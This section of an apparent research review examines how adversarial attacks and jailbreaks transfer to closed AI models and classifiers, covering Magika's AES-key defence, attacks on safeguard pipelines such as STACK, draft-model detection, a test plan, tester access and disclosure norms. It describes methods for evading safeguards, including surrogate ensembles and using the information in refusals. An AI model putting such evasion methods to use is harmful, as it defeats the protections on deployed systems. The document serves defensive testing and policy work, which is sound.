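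Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and they present their result as a sign of a general trade-off. They think it significant that disclosure reduces security at all when the attacker learns so little. The figures show that disclosure can reduce security in this game, but they are weak support for a general policy of secrecy.

Using a defence protects a model far more than keeping that defence secret. On ImageNet, a defender who discloses everything lowers the error rate by 21.75 points by using a defended model instead of an undefended one. Hiding the choice lowers it by another 0.34 points, calculated with the study's median defended surrogate. The reduction from hiding is also small with the least robust defended surrogate (0.53 points) and the most robust (0.41 points).

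Much of the cost also comes from the way the game counts errors. Defended models are less accurate even without an attack. They misclassify 28.34% of the unaltered ImageNet pictures, and the undefended models 24.22%. If the table counts only the errors that VNI-FGSM adds, it becomes:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended surrogate | 10.62 | 8.07 |

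The defended model is now the better choice against either surrogate, so the defender always uses it and loses nothing from disclosure. After the same subtraction in all 18 games, the defender loses points from disclosure in only four, and at most 0.27. A defender who cares about every error still loses the original 0.34 points. But in this game, the only reason to sometimes use an undefended model is its better accuracy on ordinary pictures.

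What the defender discloses matters too. In the disclosure game, the defender has to commit to one model and reveal which. It could instead announce that it uses an undefended model for a random 21.53% of requests, without revealing which ones. The attacker would still get 36.07 with either surrogate. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in every two-player zero-sum game, a player who openly commits to the best probabilities does as well as one who keeps them secret. The defender therefore loses the 0.34 points by revealing the actual choice. It can publish the probabilities, which in Kerckhoffs's terms are part of the design, as long as it keeps each random draw secret, like a key.

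Outside zero-sum games, a player can even gain by making its strategy public. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player gets a payoff of 1 when both sides move at once, 2 by publicly committing to one option, and up to 2.5 by publicly committing to choose between options with set probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that the real security problems it studies are generally not zero-sum. Attacks on AI models may not be zero-sum either, since an attacker has costs that do not benefit the defender.

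The game also allows the attacker only one attempt. If the defender picks a new model at random for each request, an attacker can keep sending the same picture until it reaches an undefended model. The chance of reaching one within ten requests is $1 - 0.7847^{10} \approx 91\%$. A defender who followed the recommended mix could do worse against a persistent attacker than one who openly used a defended model every time.

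These results don't show that larger disclosures are harmless. Learning only whether a model is defended tells an attacker little they couldn't have guessed, since the best strategy in the ImageNet game already uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. The weights reveal much more, and Magika is an example of what happens when an attacker has them.

### Hidden settings and a secret key in Gmail

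Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones. With the Gmail team's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious file through Gmail to their own account. It arrived, although it had to get past other checks besides Magika. They then looked for a private version of the model that would make the public one useless to attackers.

They tested each idea on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types that Magika recognised. Following Kerckhoffs's principle closely, they assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and training method and could collect similar data, but did not know the private model's weights or secret settings.

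One idea was to hide the preprocessing. The public Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. The private version read the same total, but from positions secretly shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. This sharply reduced transfer from a single surrogate. But when Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions and built each attack on many of them together, the success rate rose above 90% again. An attacker who could also query the target could narrow down the positions and needed less computing, so the positions failed the test that queries should reveal nothing about a secret.

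The protection lasted only until the attacker could train enough surrogates. A well-funded attacker can train thousands of versions of a small file classifier. Nobody is likely to train thousands of versions of a large chatbot, so hidden preprocessing might protect a chatbot for longer. However, the attacks on closed chatbots described earlier succeeded without imitating the whole target, often with just a few public CLIP models as surrogates.

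Two other defences had similar limits:

- The researchers trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This weakened attacks from a single surrogate, but an attacker who trained more models in the same way regained much of the loss.
- They also tried adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained the model to withstand changes to 10 bytes, and below 90% for 15 bytes. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time.

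The defence that worked best scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes. The model is trained on scrambled bytes, so it can still recognise file types. An attacker without the key cannot predict how a change to the file will look after scrambling, because even a small change spreads to other bytes in its block.

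Nasr and colleagues attacked this version with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key and seed. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Before the defence, an attacker with the weights could succeed 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes. Some of the successes against the defence may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also makes the classifier err. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

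One likely reason the key held up better than the hidden positions is that it has far more possible values. Even the shortest AES key has $2^{128}$, of which 512 surrogates cover practically none. There were far fewer possible shifted positions, and surrogates that had them slightly wrong were apparently still useful. Another reason is that scrambling makes two models with different keys sensitive to quite different changes. The code for the defence is public, so its protection does not depend on a secret design.

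*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) had already proposed a defence that keeps a key secret from an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the classifier's outputs. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into the network so that attacks on one copy do not transfer to copies with different keys. It also notes that an individual key for every unit would be impractical for cheap mass-market products. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls a transformation of the image, and replacing the key means retraining the model. Many such keys are easier to replace than a whole design but much harder to replace than a password.

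Gmail's key protects specifically against attackers who use the published Magika to attack the private one. Nasr and colleagues say that attacks built on entirely unrelated models might still transfer, and that an attacker who queries the private model directly does better than one who relies on transfer. An attacker with full access to the system could also defeat the defence. It is unclear whether scrambling would suit other tasks. The researchers suspect that it works here because file types differ so much that a model can still tell them apart afterwards. More than one round of AES reduced accuracy considerably, and even one round might scramble pictures or language too much for a model to interpret.

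### Secrecy as the only protection

The Magika tests support the claim that secrecy lowers the success of some attacks. They are also evidence against relying on secrecy alone, since attackers with enough computing power overcame every secret except the key. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede and colleagues similarly conclude from their strict oracle rate of 64.48% that hiding details of a detector's model and training data does not establish robustness.

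That figure applies to an attacker who can try many attacks and learn from the target which one works. An attacker who picked a surrogate at random and made a single attempt would succeed far less often, on average about 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. Whether secrecy is enough therefore depends largely on whether the attacker gets feedback and can try again.

The 2026 tests on closed chatbots are better evidence against relying on secrecy because they need no oracle. The attack by Jia and colleagues worked about two-thirds of the time in August, even though the companies kept their models' architecture and training secret. Image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer between open models too, so their failure on a closed model would be little evidence that secrecy stopped them.

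A developer can find out how much of its protection depends on secrecy by attacking its own model with full access. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence against attackers who know everything about it except a small, justified secret. A model that withstands the strongest possible attack of this kind will also withstand attackers who know less, but a model that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against better informed ones. If attacks succeed 90% of the time with the weights and 5% without them, leaked weights could remove most of the protection.

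### The cost in outside scrutiny

Even if secrecy stops some attacks, it could leave a system less safe by discouraging the people who would report its flaws. Park and Park analyse this with a game in which hackers search for flaws in open and closed systems. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while bad ones exploit or sell it. Searching an open system costs nothing, but searching a closed one takes extra work or carries legal risk. When several hackers search the same system, the chance that hacker $i$ finds a flaw first depends on skill:

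$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the hacker's skill, and $w$ is a weight that increases with skill.

Suppose there is one open and one closed system, and four equally skilled hackers, one of them bad. Each can search one system. A flaw is worth 4 to a good hacker and 40 to the bad one, and searching the closed system costs 6. The good hackers all search the open system, because searching the closed one would cost them more than its flaw is worth. If the bad hacker joins them, each of the four has an equal chance of finding the flaw first, so the bad hacker's expected gain is $40/4 = 10$. Searching the closed system alone would instead gain the bad hacker $40 - 6 = 34$. The bad hacker therefore searches the closed system and finds its flaw, while one of the good hackers finds the flaw in the open system.

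Park and Park prove a similar result for many hackers and systems. In equilibrium, bad hackers are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones. The proof assumes that bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw and that there are enough hackers that a closed system is unlikely to escape attention. That number need not be large, because if five hackers search a system on average, the chance that nobody does is under 1%.

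This result concerns incentives in a simplified model, and Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study that tests it. It requires some good hackers who can search open systems at no cost. It does not contradict the finding of Fenaux and colleagues, because the two games model different situations. The disclosure game assumes that attacks already exist and nobody reports a weakness, whereas the outcome of the hackers' game depends on who finds a weakness first, and openness affects only the cost of searching.

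For AI models, that last assumption leaves out an important drawback of openness. Publishing the weights makes searching for weaknesses easier, but it also makes attacks more effective, as the difference between 35% and 90% on Magika shows. A good hacker's report may also be less useful, because finding a weakness first matters less if the owner cannot repair it. Software companies can usually patch a bug they know about, but nobody has found a general fix for adversarial inputs, and adversarial training made Magika less accurate.

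However, secrecy and legal threats can prevent even the repairs that are possible. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to study their vulnerabilities, and that some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly.

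Publishing Magika's weights made the attack easy, but Nasr and colleagues argue that it also let researchers study a real system and develop a better defence. These researchers, however, worked at Google, had the Gmail team's cooperation and received their test files from Magika's developers. An outsider with only the published weights could have found the weakness, but could not have deployed the repair and might have hesitated to test the attack on Gmail. Permission therefore mattered as well as the weights, and Park and Park's definition of openness covers both. It includes promises not to sue researchers and payments for reports, which a company can offer without disclosing any weights.

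## What developers and outside testers can do

A company that welcomes outside reports still has to test its own model, because nobody else can train variants of it or switch off its filters.

A developer can learn whether a design choice limits transfer by training small models that differ only in that choice, then checking whether the largest effects also appear in full-size models.

A success rate also applies to only one version of a model, so the developer has to repeat the tests after every update. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the same four families of attack, 7,826 harmful requests and five judge models for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a change of judge cannot explain a difference between versions. The developer should also try new attacks built for the updated model. Further training can stop an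 old attack, but a new one might work as well as the old one did.

Developers should report results for the model alone and for the whole system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so a single success rate for both products would be wrong for at least one of them. Measuring both takes little extra work, though publishing both results shows attackers how much the system's security depends on its filters.

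A low transfer rate from one surrogate is not evidence of robustness, as the tests on the defended Swin-L classifier showed. Using several surrogates multiplies the work, but a developer who uses only one cannot tell whether that surrogate was a poor choice.

### A worked test plan

A company about to train a large closed chatbot may want to know whether a new method of refusal training limits the transfer of jailbreaks better than its old one, and how exposed the finished product will be.

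The company makes 12 model variants in six matched pairs. It pretrains six small models, each with its own random seed, using one data mixture for three of them and a second mixture for the other three. It then makes two copies of each model and gives one the old refusal training and the other the new. The seeds have to differ in pretraining because models from one pretraining run are vulnerable to nearly the same prompts.

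Suppose the effect of the new training varies between the six pairs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the average effect is then

$$2.57 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

where 2.57 is the multiplier for six observations. The comparison of the two data mixtures is much weaker, with only three pretraining runs on each side. If those runs also vary by 6 points, its margin is about 14 points.

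**Surrogates.** The company builds attacks on five models:

- a public model with internal representations similar to those of its own models
- a public model with very different representations
- a public model trained to resist jailbreaks
- a public model trained further on harmless replies from the company's current chatbot
- the current chatbot itself, as a close relative of the new one

The fourth is included because Angell and colleagues made attacks transfer better in this way without sending the target any harmful requests. A provider would have little reason to notice a customer doing the same.

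The company also builds attacks on each small variant and tries them on the other 11. Pairs that differ only in their seed are the baseline for all the other comparisons.

Each of the 300 harmful requests gets one attack from each of the five surrogates, making 1,500 attacked inputs. Ten replies to each input make 15,000 replies per model, or 180,000 for the 12 variants. The full-size model needs 30,000 because it is tested both with its filters on and with them off. The company also sends the 300 requests without any attack, and 300 harmless requests on similar subjects to count false refusals. If none of the 300 attacks from one surrogate succeeds, their true success rate on similar requests is probably below 1%.

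One language model with fixed instructions acts as the judge, scoring every reply against the original request, and people check a sample of its decisions. The judge must stay the same across versions because it affects how well a defence appears to work, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out.

A panel of judges is safer than a single judge when the company scores an attack by the best of ten replies. In the study of Claude models, at least four of five judges had to agree. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies as harmful and their errors are independent, at least four will flag the same harmless reply only 0.003% of the time. If each recognises 90% of harmful replies, at least four will recognise about 92% of them. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual false-alarm rate would be higher.

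**Full access.** As a last step, the company attacks the full-size model using its weights. The table gives some possible results.

| Invented result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The new training lowers the rate by 15 points for every surrogate | Using it in the full-size model and repeating the test there |
| It lowers the rate by 4 points | No decision without more training runs |
| It lowers the rate for some surrogates and raises it for others | Choosing the method on other grounds, such as usefulness |
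| Attacks on the full-size model succeed 30% of the time without filters and 2% with them | Crediting the filters, and not selling access without them |
| Attacks from four surrogates succeed 1% of the time, and from the fifth 25% | Treating the model as vulnerable at 25% |
| All five surrogates give 1% or less, but attacks with the weights succeed 60% of the time | Guarding the weights closely, and making no claim of robustness |
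| All five give 1% or less, and attacks with the weights succeed 3% of the time | Claiming that this version resists the kinds of attack tested |

### Safeguards outside the model

If the filters provide most of the protection, the company needs to know how reliable they are. An input classifier checks the user's request and an output classifier checks the reply. Angell and colleagues favour such safeguards because they doubt that more refusal training would remove the flaw that jailbreaks exploit. A company can also audit, adjust and replace a classifier without retraining the model.

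Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice in the summer of 2026. In July it restored the model with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That figure does not show how well the classifier stops new techniques. In August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless requests were setting them off, according to Constantin in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

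These false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin blocks more requests from legitimate users.

The main objection is that attacks may transfer to classifiers too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put an input classifier and an output classifier around an open model. An existing attack failed on every request in a set of especially harmful ones, but attacks prepared on different classifiers succeeded on 33%. That figure somewhat overstates pure transfer, because the researchers picked the most promising attacks by trying them on the target's individual classifiers. But they also set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, which is far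 stricter than most products could tolerate.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found that attacks rarely transferred between guard models. The researchers altered harmless images so that a guard model would flag them as unsafe. The images succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were built for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on three others, a difference the researchers attribute to the models' different vision encoders. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker wants to disrupt a competitor's service without harming their own, so they had no reason to make the attack transfer. The low rates show that attacks don't automatically transfer between guard models, but an attacker who aimed for transfer might do much better.

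A classifier adds less protection if it shares the model's weaknesses. Suppose 30% of attacks get past the model and 10% get past the classifier. If the two are independent, 3% get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 10% get past both. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make their safeguard models unlike public ones, for instance by training them on private data, and to avoid publicly releasing those safeguard models or closely related ones.

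"STACK: Adversarial Attacks on LLM Safeguard Pipelines" recommends making every refusal look the same. The paper's attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which component had blocked each attempt. Identical refusals would also hide this information from honest outside testers, but a company can share it privately with testers it has approved.

### Using transfer to detect jailbreaks

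Transfer can also help defenders. If a jailbreak written for a large model often works on a small one, the small one can serve as an alarm. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose this procedure:

1. A very small "draft" model writes 20 replies to the user's prompt.
2. A guard model reads each reply with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning.
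3. If more than 15% of the drafts raise a warning, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the prompt.
4. Otherwise the prompt goes to the main model, and the user never sees the drafts.

The jailbreak does not have to work on the draft model every time. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft raises a warning, and assume that the drafts are independent. The chance of blocking the prompt is

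$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{20}{i} p^i (1-p)^{20-i}$$

This is about 89% when $p$ is 0.3 but only 13% when $p$ is 0.1. The method therefore works well against jailbreaks that transfer moderately often and poorly against those that rarely transfer.

The results fit this pattern. Cai and colleagues used draft models with 125 million and 135 million parameters to protect three much larger open models. Compared with a guard that read only the prompt, the better draft model reduced missed attacks by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for attacks made with Zou and colleagues' gradient-guided search, which transferred to some small models up to 88% of the time. It was only 7.74% for attacks made with AutoDAN, an evolutionary search whose prompts mostly transferred less than 20% of the time.

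The draft method also missed 17.38% fewer attacks on average than a guard that waited for the main model's reply. The standard deviation was 44.65%, so it probably missed more attacks than that guard for some combinations of attack and model.

The system was right on 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only guard. But if one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a 2% false-alarm rate still means that the system blocks about 20 harmless prompts for every jailbreak sent. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, and questions about medicine or computer security would presumably cause more false alarms.

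Catching an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard. Waiting for the main model's reply took up to 8.8 seconds with one model and more than 334 seconds with another. A commercial service would reply much faster than that, so checking drafts would save it less time. The service would also have to run the guard model on 20 drafts for every prompt, and the guard in these tests had 8 billion parameters, many times more than the draft models.

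An attacker who knows about the screening could look for prompts that work on the main model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they did not test this claim. Some attacks may get through without that effort. A very small model probably cannot follow a request written in a cipher, for example, so its drafts would be harmless nonsense.

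The method seems best suited to catching jailbreaks that someone has built on a public model and that already work on several others. Cai and colleagues built their test attacks directly on the main models, so they may have underestimated how well the method would catch such jailbreaks.

### What outside testers need

Outsiders cannot carry out most of the test plan without the developer's help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide what access to give and often limit it to queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the alternatives to query-only access. It deals with tests of what a model can do, but the same kinds of access would help explain transfer.

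| Access | Questions it would help answer | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a fixed version, with filters on or off | Did the model or a filter stop the attack? Did the model change between tests? | Testers see harmful answers and learn what the filters miss |
| Log probabilities and internal numbers | How near did a failed attack come? How similar is the model to a public surrogate? | Testers could work out parts of the architecture |
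| Gradients and full internals | How much of the protection depends on secrecy? | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model or build stronger attacks |
| Selected training facts | What do the surrogate and target share? | Attackers could choose better surrogates, and competitors could copy methods |

Letting testers query the model with its filters on and off seems the best place to start. This would decide between several of the rival explanations for a refusal without revealing any weights. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access, along with access to checkpoints saved during training and to versions without refusal training. Checkpoints could show when in training an attack stopped working. Testers also need continued access to old versions, or nobody can repeat their results after an update.

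Access to internals requires more protection, but a developer can give testers this access without handing over the weights. It can let them run approved calculations through an interface while the model stays on its own servers, or invite them to work on site. Charnock and colleagues also suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of everything a tester does. These measures take staff time, and testers will still know about any weaknesses they find.

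Developers can easily share facts about a model's training, such as that it uses a relative of CLIP or shares pretraining data with a public model. These facts would help testers choose surrogates, but would not show which design choice stopped an attack. The risk depends on which fact is shared. Revealing whether an image classifier was defended did very little harm in the game that Fenaux and colleagues analysed, but the name of a public encoder could be valuable to an attacker.

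A developer can sometimes answer a question without disclosing the facts behind the answer. For instance, OpenAI confirmed to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Similarly, a developer could compute its model's similarity to ten public models and tell a tester only which was closest. The tester would have to trust the calculation unless an auditor with fuller access checked it.

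Outside testers need time as much as access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who get three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. They can replay known attacks, but they would struggle to build new ones on five surrogates. A longer testing period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model before testing ends.

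### System cards and European law

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, already states which of the two models each evaluation covers. Outside evaluators tested versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The card has sections on attacks against the safeguards and on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Its summary and table of contents do not mention a transfer test. Reporting one would require only a small table of attack success rates by surrogate model, with the filters on and off.

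The EU AI Act does not clearly require such a table. Two of its articles set related requirements, but neither mentions transfer. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to have an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

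Companies can use a code of practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance another way. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later.

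The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. It states that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. It also calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, but does not single out transfer. A regulator could reasonably argue that state-of-the-art testing of a closed model includes attacks developed on several surrogate models, but a company could satisfy the wording with other adversarial tests.

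Under the code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days counts as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that simple query access meets the lowest of the code's standards and full access to internals meets the highest, but this is their interpretation of the code.

### Warning other developers

A tester who finds that an attack works on one company's model has good reason to suspect that it works on others. The Roaccutane photograph, for instance, misled chatbots from several companies. If the tester reports the attack to only one company, the others remain vulnerable, and a public fix may alert attackers to the weakness.

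Reporting channels usually belong to a single developer. Anthropic, for example, invites researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting service HackerOne. It has also drafted a scale from 0 to 4, meant to give developers and governments a shared way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The score depends on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

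None of the four criteria measures transfer. The second covers universality, so a jailbreak that works for many tasks on one model can score higher than one that works for a single task on every major chatbot. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise a score when the criteria underestimate the risk, but listing the affected models separately would be clearer. A developer that received the report could then see whether its model was listed or had not been tested.

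A warning can be useful without including the attack itself. The first message could name the type of input, the models affected, and the success rate, along with the judge used to measure it. The sender could then give the full attack only to security teams that need it to reproduce the failure, and delay publication until they have had time to respond. Even a brief warning reveals a company's weakness to its competitors, and could help attackers if it leaked. Warnings are most useful to companies with classifiers outside the model, because they may be able to block the attack long before they could retrain the model.

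Independent evaluators are well placed to send these warnings because they can try the same attack on several companies' models. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, found weaknesses in the safeguards of both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets and still permit warnings about shared weaknesses, but only if the companies include that exception before testing begins.
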